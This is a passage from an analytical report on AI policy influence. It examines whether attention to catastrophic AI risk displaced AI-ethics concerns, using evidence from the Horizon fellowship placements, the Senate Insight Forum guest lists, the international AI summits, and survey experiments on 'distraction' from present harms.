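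Training takes about ten weeks, part-time and mostly online. Fellows learn who does what in Washington and how to write for policymakers, and they hear from people who have worked there for years. The first congressional fellows trained full-time in Washington for three weeks.

Fellows and offices then interview each other. Horizon's staff make introductions and coach the fellows but do not assign them to offices. In the first year, fellows bound for Congress had three weeks to find a host and the others had two months, and anyone who didn't find one had to leave the programme. Few fellows, if any, have failed to find a host. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives a placement rate of 100% as of when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows.

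In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year plus a health insurance stipend, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Rutgers University lists a 2026 range of $78,000 to more than $190,000. Zwetsloot said he kept pay well below what technology companies offer because he wanted people who would later accept a government salary.

Fellows in Congress research policy, brief members, prepare hearings and draft legislation. They and their host offices decide on the subjects. Zwetsloot's examples in 2023 included internet-era infrastructure in Africa, biotechnology research in Russia and "auditing A.I. tools for equity", and one fellow had helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests. He chose these examples while answering critics, so they may not be typical. But auditing AI tools for equity is a central subject of AI ethics, and the largest funder of AI safety created the programme that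 supported this work.

### Politico's investigation

In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Horizon fellows were working for senators involved in the main AI bills. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to help him write AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Current or former fellows had also gone to the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September showed at least two fellows attending.

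The same investigation revealed the licensing proposal that Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. Alstott was not a Horizon fellow, so his email is better evidence of how easily a well-connected outside expert can reach Congress than of what fellows do there.

Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws or educate lawmakers where their backers might gain. He saw a conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI, which it had given $30 million in 2017, and to Anthropic, in which Dustin Moskovitz had invested. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about secrecy. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an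 attempt to hide where they came from. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a nominally independent foundation to supply congressional offices with foreign policy experts.

Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue policy goals, and that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or steer them to particular offices. He would not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while the programme was part of Open Philanthropy. He called the suggestion of a financial motive "misguided".

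The offices mostly played down what their fellows did. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan, only that the senator made his own decisions. Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised its fellow, and the House Science Committee said that its fellow worked under the committee's policy staff. Young's office said that his fellow had "limited involvement" in AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mainly on a law about chips and science, and the committee had since hired that person full-time. Rounds's office did not respond.

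Zwetsloot's denial of screening is probably accurate, but it doesn't rule out self-selection by applicants. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also promised to value "ideological diversity". Being interested in catastrophe is different from believing it is likely, but an advertisement that mentions the interest will attract people who hold the belief. Effective altruism's main website still lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "global catastrophic risks". Horizon also recruits much more widely, including through university careers pages, and some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI.

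Skaggs's objection is easier to act on than Stretton's. Stretton's rule would exclude almost every outside fellow from the work that makes them useful, since most foundations that care enough about technology to pay for fellows also have opinions on technology policy. Disclosure would leave the fellows in their posts and let the public judge. POGO has itself asked for disclosure forms that anyone can read online and a one-year ban on former fellows lobbying the office they served.

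### Horizon and its critics since 2023

The programme has kept growing, from more than 85 fellows and alumni in 2025 to more than 100 in 2026, by Horizon's own count. Over 90% of its alumni work full-time in policy or government, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). In late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Others had gone to the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House and think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original budget for the first fellows. Horizon's other donors include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

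Scrutiny now comes mostly from Republicans. In summer 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked four federal agencies whether they had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to staff President Biden's AI programme with people paid by technology billionaires. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* names Moskovitz and points out that agencies need not report these assignments to the government's personnel office. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how many such people an agency has.

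Critics had in mind people such as Ben Buchanan, a CSET scholar whom Jason Matheny brought into the White House under the Act. Buchanan went on to help design the restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) found that Georgetown paid his salary but that, in his case, the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan said he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

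Cruz also wrote to Matheny in September 2024 to ask for a detailed account of RAND's part in Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, as Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reports. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico feature from the winter after the order, credits RAND with "a crucial role" in drafting it. Shortly before the order, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action due the following week. Supplying analysis is a smaller role than drafting, and think tanks have an incentive to exaggerate their influence when talking to their own staff. Still, Matheny's remark is the strongest evidence that an institution with Open Philanthropy's money helped to shape a major federal decision on AI, and it did so without needing a placed fellow.

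By September 2026 the Trump administration was publicly attacking effective altruism by name. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Department of War post that began "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a senior Pentagon official who called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The Pentagon is presumably less willing to take a Horizon fellow now than it was in 2023.

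Coefficient Giving has meanwhile built up its own presence in Washington. Its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) says that Watney is taking over US AI policy from Luke Muehlhauser, whose team will focus on other countries. Watney's grantmakers must work in person in Washington, according to Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. Coefficient Giving's *Zachary Atran* describes an early recruit who joined in March 2026 and was previously a senior policy adviser to Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat prominent on AI. Hiring people who already know Congress is quicker than training engineers and waiting for them to learn how it works.

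### TechCongress and AAAS

AI ethics has no fellowship of its own on Horizon's scale, but two older programmes place technologists without regard to either agenda. Travis Moore founded TechCongress after struggling, as a congressional aide, with a cybersecurity bill that nobody in Congress could explain to him, so that he had to ask a large technology company. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reports that TechCongress had sent nearly 100 fellows to Congress by the end of 2023. LinkedIn's Reid Hoffman funded its launch, but it has since given up corporate money in favour of funding from foundations such as Knight and Ford.

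Ford's money does not fund fellows specifically for AI ethics. Moore considers it a "red flag" when an applicant wants to work only on AI. According to TechCongress, the fellows who started in January 2025 covered subjects from consumer rights to export controls, and one of them, Akash Wasil, went to the House committee on competition with China to work on AI and chips.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in government for 50 years, including more than 270 in 2023. That autumn it added six fellows to work only on AI. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had suggested the idea to AAAS's chief executive over dinner in July. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia together provided about 35% of the funding, and Horizon contributed $150,000. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists the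 fellows' hosts as the Senate Banking Committee and the offices of Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Mark Kelly and Bill Cassidy. AAAS said the companies had no say in who the fellows were or where they went. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute was still concerned, citing the industry's long record of using money to "tilt the playing field".

Horizon's fellows are therefore a small share of the staff that outside organizations place in Congress. Its critics have a stronger case about where its fellows worked in 2023 and how few people the AI ethics community had in similar positions. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, called the money for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". The Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji thought the civil rights groups were far outmatched, although the Algorithmic Justice League, the ACLU and others had just held a briefing on Capitol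 Hill that Senator Cory Booker attended.

### The authors of the AI Bill of Rights

AI ethics scholars had held better positions in the White House than any fellow. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, joined the Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2021 to lead its work on science and society. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, known for their research on algorithmic fairness, joined as assistant directors. Under Nelson they helped write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the office published in October 2022. It set out five protections that people should have when automated systems affect their lives, including protection from algorithmic discrimination and the option of dealing with a human instead. The blueprint was not binding, but in it the White House endorsed the AI ethics community's main demands.

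Matheny held a senior post in the same office for part of that time, so both communities had access to the White House at the same time. His colleagues were still able to write about discrimination while he worked on national security.

Outside money may have helped here as well. In letters in 2024, Cruz cited a report that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had paid for associates to work in the science office while it pursued an "aggressive agenda" on algorithmic discrimination. Cruz did not show that those associates wrote the blueprint. The report is still awkward for Venkatasubramanian, who had accused Open Philanthropy of copying Schmidt's "playbook" of planting people in Washington.

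These posts depended on the president. Nelson and Venkatasubramanian had left well before the 2024 election, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. No one in Trump's science office appears to have a similar role on civil rights and AI. Republicans in Congress have also opposed this agenda. Cruz, now chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, has investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that helped create a Texas bill on AI. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* accuses the group of promoting "left-wing AI laws".

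The change of president is enough to explain this loss, without attributing it to AI safety. AI ethics had relied heavily on appointments in one administration for access, while Horizon, on the AI safety side, had placed people with both parties and could continue to do so after the election.

### Does a fellow take anyone's place?

An office does not have to dismiss anyone to afford a fellow, and fellows do not seem to compete much with each other for hosts. When Open Philanthropy advertised the first fellowships, it noted that TechCongress had received seven offers for each fellow in 2020, and that 100 offices had wanted one of AAAS's 30 congressional fellows in 2019, so at least 70 went without. At that level of demand, another Horizon fellow is much more likely to go to an office that would otherwise have had no fellow than to keep out a specialist in discrimination. An office can also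 host more than one fellow, as Heinrich and Rounds did when they each took an AAAS fellow while they already had one from Horizon.

Displacement is more plausible when the fellowship ends, because the office pays for permanent jobs from its own budget. Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of TechCongress's fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third could. When the Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow, it filled a post that someone else might have had. An applicant from a civil rights group would have competed with someone who had already worked there for a year at no cost to the committee. Fellows from any program have this advantage, but a community with more fellows gets it more often.

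A fellow also affects what the member spends time on. One who knows about engineered viruses will notice bills on them, perhaps while paying less attention to bills on hiring software. But an office with nobody who understands AI may do nothing about either, or rely on a company to brief it. Lieu's experience suggests that a shortage of advocates held AI ethics back more than lawmakers' unwillingness to listen. He said in November 2023 that very few of the people who came to him asked for rules on biased facial recognition, and that he thought they should.

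### Have fellows changed what members introduced?

There is little public evidence that fellows have changed policy. The most suggestive case is that of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and in 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The Senate later included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Many people in AI safety favour limits on chip exports to China, and Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill. But national security hawks want the same limits for their own reasons, so Banks might well have introduced the bill anyway. In a profile of another fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Horizon credits her with work "supporting export controls". That is good evidence of what she worked on,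 but weak evidence about whether the committee would have acted differently without her.

The origin of Blumenthal's licensing plan is no clearer. A fellow from OpenAI worked in his office, but he had also heard the case for licences from others, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had urged Congress to adopt them. By contrast, the AI Bill of Rights is well documented as the work of AI ethics scholars.

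Fellows' influence is hard to detect because offices choose their fellows. A senator who already cares about Chinese chips will pick someone who knows about chips, and the bill that follows will look like the result of the fellow's influence. Because more offices want fellows than get them, researchers could compare offices that got one with offices that wanted one and missed out. They could count the AI bills each office introduced over the next two years, sorted by whether they dealt with present harms or catastrophic risk. If the offices with Horizon fellows introduced more bills on catastrophic risk and just as many on present harms, the fellows would have expanded the agenda. Fewer bills on present harms would point to crowding out, provided the two groups of offices had similar interests to begin with.

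## Who gets a seat at official forums and AI summits?

A fellow's influence is hard to measure, but anyone can count the guests at an official meeting if the host publishes their names. Seats are also the resource with the most nearly fixed supply, so if concern about catastrophic risk crowds out AI ethics anywhere, it should be visible in the guest lists. The most useful lists come from a series of US Senate meetings in autumn 2023 and from the international AI summits that began in Britain that November.

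### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer thought that ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. With Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he hosted nine closed meetings, the AI Insight Forums, where experts could debate in front of senators. Fortune (2023) put the number of guests at 165. The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later published a list of 174 names. Their list is longer because it includes a second person from nine of the organisations at the first forum.

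The table sorts the 165 guests by their employers and the work they are known for. "Companies" includes investors and trade associations, and "AI ethics" includes civil rights and digital rights groups. An academic counts towards a community only if their work clearly belongs to it. Some guests could fit more than one category. Margaret Mitchell, for example, counts as AI ethics here although she works for the AI company Hugging Face.

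| Date (2023) | Subject | Guests | Companies | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | 22 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
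| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 December | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 165 | 68 | 31 | 5 |

Unions had another 16 seats, and most of the remaining 45 guests were academics, think tank staff or officials. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) uses broader categories and counts 44 people from industry and nearly 40 from civil society among the first 108 guests. Its "civil society" category includes unions and conservative think tanks, so it covers much more than AI ethics.

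AI ethics had about six times as many seats as AI safety. Only one of the nine forums was mainly about catastrophic risk, and even at that one the two communities had three seats each. The five AI safety guests were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The AI safety total would rise to nine if it included the guests from CSET and CNAS, the two security think tanks that Open Philanthropy supported.

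These numbers understate how often senators heard about catastrophe, because some company guests were worried about it too. Elon Musk and Anthropic's Jack Clark attended the first forum, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan attended the eighth. But many other company guests took the opposite view. Schumer opened the eighth forum by asking all 17 guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter.

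The same forum also discussed present harms. Okezue Bell, the president of the youth group Fidutam, argued that discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into much larger dangers, and several guests thought that dealing with short-term harms would prepare governments for long-term ones. So the session on catastrophic risk partly became the kind of joint hearing favored by people who want the two communities to cooperate.

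The companies' advantage was greater than their 41% of the seats suggests, because they dominated the forum most senators attended. More than 65 senators came to the opening forum, though they could not ask questions, and about 60% of the guests represented companies. Only two senators besides the hosts are known to have attended any part of the eighth forum's discussion, although an unusually large number of congressional staff came. Julia Stoyanovich, who studies responsible AI at New York University, was pleased that the later forums were more balanced but pointed out that the first was probably the most visible.

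Even guests with a seat could get little time to speak. The forum on high-impact uses gave 16 people two hours, or at most seven and a half minutes each on average. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, said she had no time to speak again about discrimination in banking. Several people in the room told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of time.

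### Bletchley Park

The British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on the same day as that forum, so Mitchell was in Washington while others from Hugging Face were in Britain. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil society organisations, 40 companies and other industry bodies, 27 foreign governments and seven international organisations.

On the whole, AI ethics and AI safety were about equally well represented. About seven of the 46 clearly belong to AI ethics: the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the Mozilla Foundation, Real ML and Responsible AI UK. About seven belong to AI safety: the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, GovAI, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. RAND and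 the Partnership on AI are harder to classify, and some individual academics were prominent in one community or the other. Apollo Research and Conjecture, which work on AI safety, were on the industry list.

The programme was much less even. Four of the summit's eight roundtables were about risks. Three of those dealt with possible catastrophes from the misuse of advanced models, unexpected jumps in their abilities, and the loss of human control. Only the fourth covered bias, election disruption, crime and inequality. The other four roundtables were about what developers, governments, the international community and scientists should do.

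The UK government explained beforehand that its focus was not meant to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses. It thought that national laws and existing international processes, such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe, were the best way to deal with those problems, and that the summit should not duplicate them. This makes some sense for rules, because a country can regulate hiring software on its own but can't protect itself alone from a pathogen that someone designs abroad with AI. The explanation is weaker for attention. US Vice President Kamala Harris and Elon Musk came to Bletchley, and reporters came with them, whereas OECD working groups rarely attract such prominent guests or press coverage.

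Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals complained to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter. The campaign group Connected by Data, the Open Rights Group and the TUC, which represents Britain's trade unions, organised the letter, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The signatories wrote that "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised by the Summit". They objected to the influence of large companies and to what they considered speculation about remote existential risks. They wanted the summit to address the problems of people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan.

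The guest list supports their complaint, especially about workers. It includes no trade unions, although the letter's signatories included the TUC, its American counterpart the AFL-CIO and international federations representing tens of millions of workers. Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International are missing too. But AI Now and Mozilla both signed the letter and had seats. Bletchley therefore excluded unions and large human rights groups much more than AI ethics research institutes. In the Senate, Schumer gave unions more than three times as many seats as AI safety, so a host who worries about doomsday scenarios can still include workers.

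Whether alarm about catastrophic risk helped or hurt AI ethics groups depends on whether Britain would have held a summit without it, since catastrophic risk was the government's stated reason for this one. If there would have been no summit otherwise, the seven AI ethics groups gained seats because of the alarm. If Sunak would have invited the same leaders to a general meeting about AI, the ethics groups probably lost some seats and certainly lost time on the programme. It seems more likely that there would have been no summit in autumn 2023, but nobody can be sure.

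AI ethics groups used their access to object to the agenda. Twelve guests signed CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which called for enforcement of existing laws, independent testing and new powers for regulators. They also noted that only a small subset of civil society had been invited and asked for more voices from outside the richer countries. One signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, works on extreme risks, so support for these demands extended beyond AI ethics groups. CDT's chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, said in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that the focus on long-term harms "might distract" policymakers from AI's existing effects on people's rights.

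### Who gained when safety lost its prominence?

The later summits are a better test than Bletchley of whether AI safety crowds out AI ethics. Seats and speaking time are limited at all of them, so if safety had been keeping ethics out, ethics should have gained more of both as hosts lost interest in safety.

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024, partly online. They called it the AI Seoul Summit and gave innovation and inclusion equal billing with safety. A Korean official told Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'* that the aim was to expand "beyond AI safety alone". The event was much smaller than Bletchley, and the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows how the cuts fell:

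| Organisations listed | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic and civil society | 46 | 9 | −80% |
| Industry | 40 | 18 | −55% |
| Clearly AI ethics | about 7 | 2 | −5 |
| Clearly AI safety | about 7 | 2 | −5 |

The two AI ethics groups were the Ada Lovelace Institute and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The two AI safety groups were the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI. Both communities lost places, while companies went from slightly fewer places than academia and civil society to twice as many. These figures count organisations, not people, and exclude anyone who attended only the related AI Global Forum, but the shift towards industry is large.

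Ten countries and the EU also signed a declaration in Seoul committing them to "actively" include a wide range of people in discussions of AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. This was a concession to critics who had complained about Bletchley, but it did not help them at the Seoul summit, which invited only nine academic and civil society organisations.

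By February 2025 the event had become the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris with India. It was much larger than its predecessors, with over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. The agenda had also moved towards the concerns of AI ethics. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* lists five work streams: AI in public services, changes to jobs, culture and innovation, trust, and international rules. Most of these subjects would have been covered in a single roundtable at Bletchley.

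AI ethics groups almost certainly had more seats in Paris than at Bletchley. TEDIC's *AI Action Summit* describes how its executive director, Maricarmen Sequera, took part in the forum at the Grand Palais. TEDIC is a digital rights group from Latin America, a region with very few civil society organisations on the Bletchley list.

But many who attended thought they had little influence. France had stressed civil society's participation, yet DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) found that opportunities to participate were limited. ARTICLE 19's *AI Summit* complained of lip service to human rights and a shift towards deregulation. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Action Summit in Paris* called the event a missed opportunity to challenge the belief that bigger AI models are better. The Bletchley letter had also called that earlier summit, which centred on safety, a missed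 opportunity.

AI safety advocates were at least as unhappy. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* contrasts the first two summits, which had a narrow focus, with the Paris summit, which France modelled on the UN's climate conferences. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* reports that many groups that were enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed with the Paris declaration. Discussions of loss of control had largely moved to side events.

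Investment replaced safety as the summit's main focus. The summit produced announcements of €109 billion in AI investment, and the more than 100 events around it included a Business Day for companies and investors at Station F, a start-up centre. CSIS describes industry and investors looking for deals while the other participants seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". France had good reason to want this focus, since it had about 590 AI start-ups and one of Europe's best-known AI companies, Mistral, which had raised €385 million in a single round.

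Seoul and Paris are therefore evidence against the simplest version of crowding out. When safety lost prominence, AI ethics gained subjects on the agenda and probably seats, but not the attention of heads of government, which went mostly to growth and competition. An AI ethics group that blamed AI safety for its weak position at Bletchley would have expected to do much better in Paris.

A weakness of this comparison is that the host changed along with the agenda. A French government looking for investment might have given AI ethics a minor role even if nobody had ever worried about extinction. AI safety may also have done lasting damage by then, for instance by making governments impatient with any discussion of risk. But the simpler explanation is that hosts invite people who serve the hosts' purposes, which changed between London and Paris.

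India held the fourth summit in Delhi in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit. No summit title has replaced "safety" with "ethics" or "rights." Titles are weak evidence of who is invited, but they indicate what each host wanted the event to be known for.

### Seats on standing bodies

A standing advisory body can give a member more influence than a summit, because it meets repeatedly and members can follow up on earlier points. The AI Safety and Security Board, which the US Department of Homeland Security created in April 2024, was one of the most prominent. Thirteen of its 22 members ran companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Five members came from civil rights or AI ethics, and none came from an AI safety nonprofit. The five included Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for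 Civil Rights Under Law.

The word "safety" in the board's name is misleading here, because the board dealt with the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. But its membership resembled that of the Senate forums, with many members from companies, fewer from AI ethics and very few independent voices on catastrophic risk. All five of its civil rights and AI ethics members had attended an Insight Forum, which suggests that being invited to one official body helps people get invited to others. They lost their places in January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees.

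The United Nations chose a different model in August 2025, when the General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve as individuals, not as representatives of organisations. They assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which can include both present harms and catastrophic risk. Advocacy groups cannot hold seats, but the panel's members can still consider their research.

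### What a seat can change

Guests are most likely to change a text when they help write it. At Bletchley, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the roundtable on risks to society. The UK government's programme had described these risks in ordinary terms, as election disruption, bias, crime and inequality. The summary the government later published in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) applied AI safety's strongest term to these harms, which AI ethics studies, calling them "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

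Officials discussed the points in each summary with the session's chair. Schaake also signed the critical communiqué, so she is the most likely source of the new emphasis, though that is an inference from her role. Someone at the roundtable on loss of control also influenced its summary, which raised the possibility of "even a pause" in some development of advanced AI, seven months after the Future of Life Institute had called for one in its letter.

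Neither phrase was binding. The government published the summaries as chair of the summit and stressed that they were not British policy. A seat also let some guests speak directly to leaders. Amba Kak of AI Now attended both days and used the smaller meeting on the second to warn government leaders and company executives about concentrated power (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*). Few campaigners get such an audience, but it is hard to connect her speech to any later decision.

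The Insight Forums show that a seat can achieve little when someone else writes the text. In May 2024 the four senators published a "roadmap" for AI policy. They recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and development and left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees. On discrimination, they acknowledged only that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", but they called for existing civil rights laws to apply effectively to AI and encouraged committees to look for gaps in those laws.

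Some of the roadmap's harshest critics had attended the forums. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected their reactions. Hewitt compared the roadmap to a treadmill, with much effort and little progress. Alondra Nelson thought the senators had stripped out public benefit, corporate accountability and fundamental rights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian complained that they had favoured narrow technical research although participants had repeatedly asked for research on AI's place in society. The law professor Spencer Overton found the word "bias" only three times in the document, including twice in the appendix. Wiley was more positive and called the roadmap a "first small step".

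AI safety is hard to blame for this result. The senators supported funding for the US AI Safety Institute and suggested a framework for deciding when an AI system is dangerous enough to classify, but they proposed no binding limits on advanced models. The largest figure in the roadmap was for research spending, which companies wanted. AI ethics had 31 seats across the nine forums but no part in drafting the roadmap.

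Attending also had a drawback for critics of the industry. According to the senators, everyone at the forum on innovation agreed that the government should spend at least the recommended sums on AI research. Nelson, Venkatasubramanian and Tegmark were all there, so the senators could present the $32 billion as a consensus that included critics. The protections those critics wanted, on which the guests did not all agree, were left for further study. AI Now's directors, Kak and Sarah Myers West, called the whole series a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process.

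Schumer replied that he had only ever meant the roadmap to inform the committees that would write legislation, Lawfare reported. This is a fair description of what the forums could do, but it also means that 165 people had advised four senators who were not yet writing a law. Five days after the roadmap appeared, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 52 other organisations and advocates published a "shadow report" presenting a decade of research on the harms of AI (EPIC, 2024).

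## Has attention to catastrophic risk reduced attention to present harms?

Part of the distraction argument is that people who read that AI may kill everyone will care less about present harms, such as a biased hiring program. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain by showing them warnings of extinction and then asking what worried them. They found no consistent sign of distraction.

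### Five headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

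The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so participants in the second instead rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and, separately, how significant the impact would be. Participants in the third answered all three questions.

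| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
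| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that some would appear true by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards to compensate.

The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. This effect shows that people noticed the headlines, which they would have to do to be distracted by them.

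Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also increases, though only one is clearly different from zero. The one decrease was in the second experiment, where the expected impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, narrowly missing statistical significance at the 0.05 level. The third experiment, which was larger, did not replicate this fall. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42 but compatible with a small one.

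In the third experiment, people in all the groups thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. It is strange to rate human extinction as no more significant than misinformation or job losses. This casts some doubt on the impact question, which was the only one to produce a hint of distraction from immediate harms.

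### What the experiments leave out

The experiments measure the effect of five additional headlines, not of earlier warnings about extinction. By February 2024, both open letters and the Bletchley summit had been in the news, and many participants, including those in the control group, must have heard of them. If that coverage had already distracted people from present harms, it would have done so in all four groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal it.

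Participants also saw the headlines once and answered immediately. A year of such stories could have a larger effect if each one adds a little, or a smaller one if people get used to them. Hoes and Gilardi could show one group headlines about extinction without taking away a story on hiring software, but an editor with one space on the front page has to choose between them. Their experiments are good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't make people worry less about other things, but they provide little evidence on whether stories about extinction displace other stories in newspapers.

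Rating scales have a similar weakness, because a participant can give every risk the highest score. Someone who is very worried about both extinction and discrimination may still write to a member of Congress about only one. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they base their case against distraction on the ratings.

### When people have to choose

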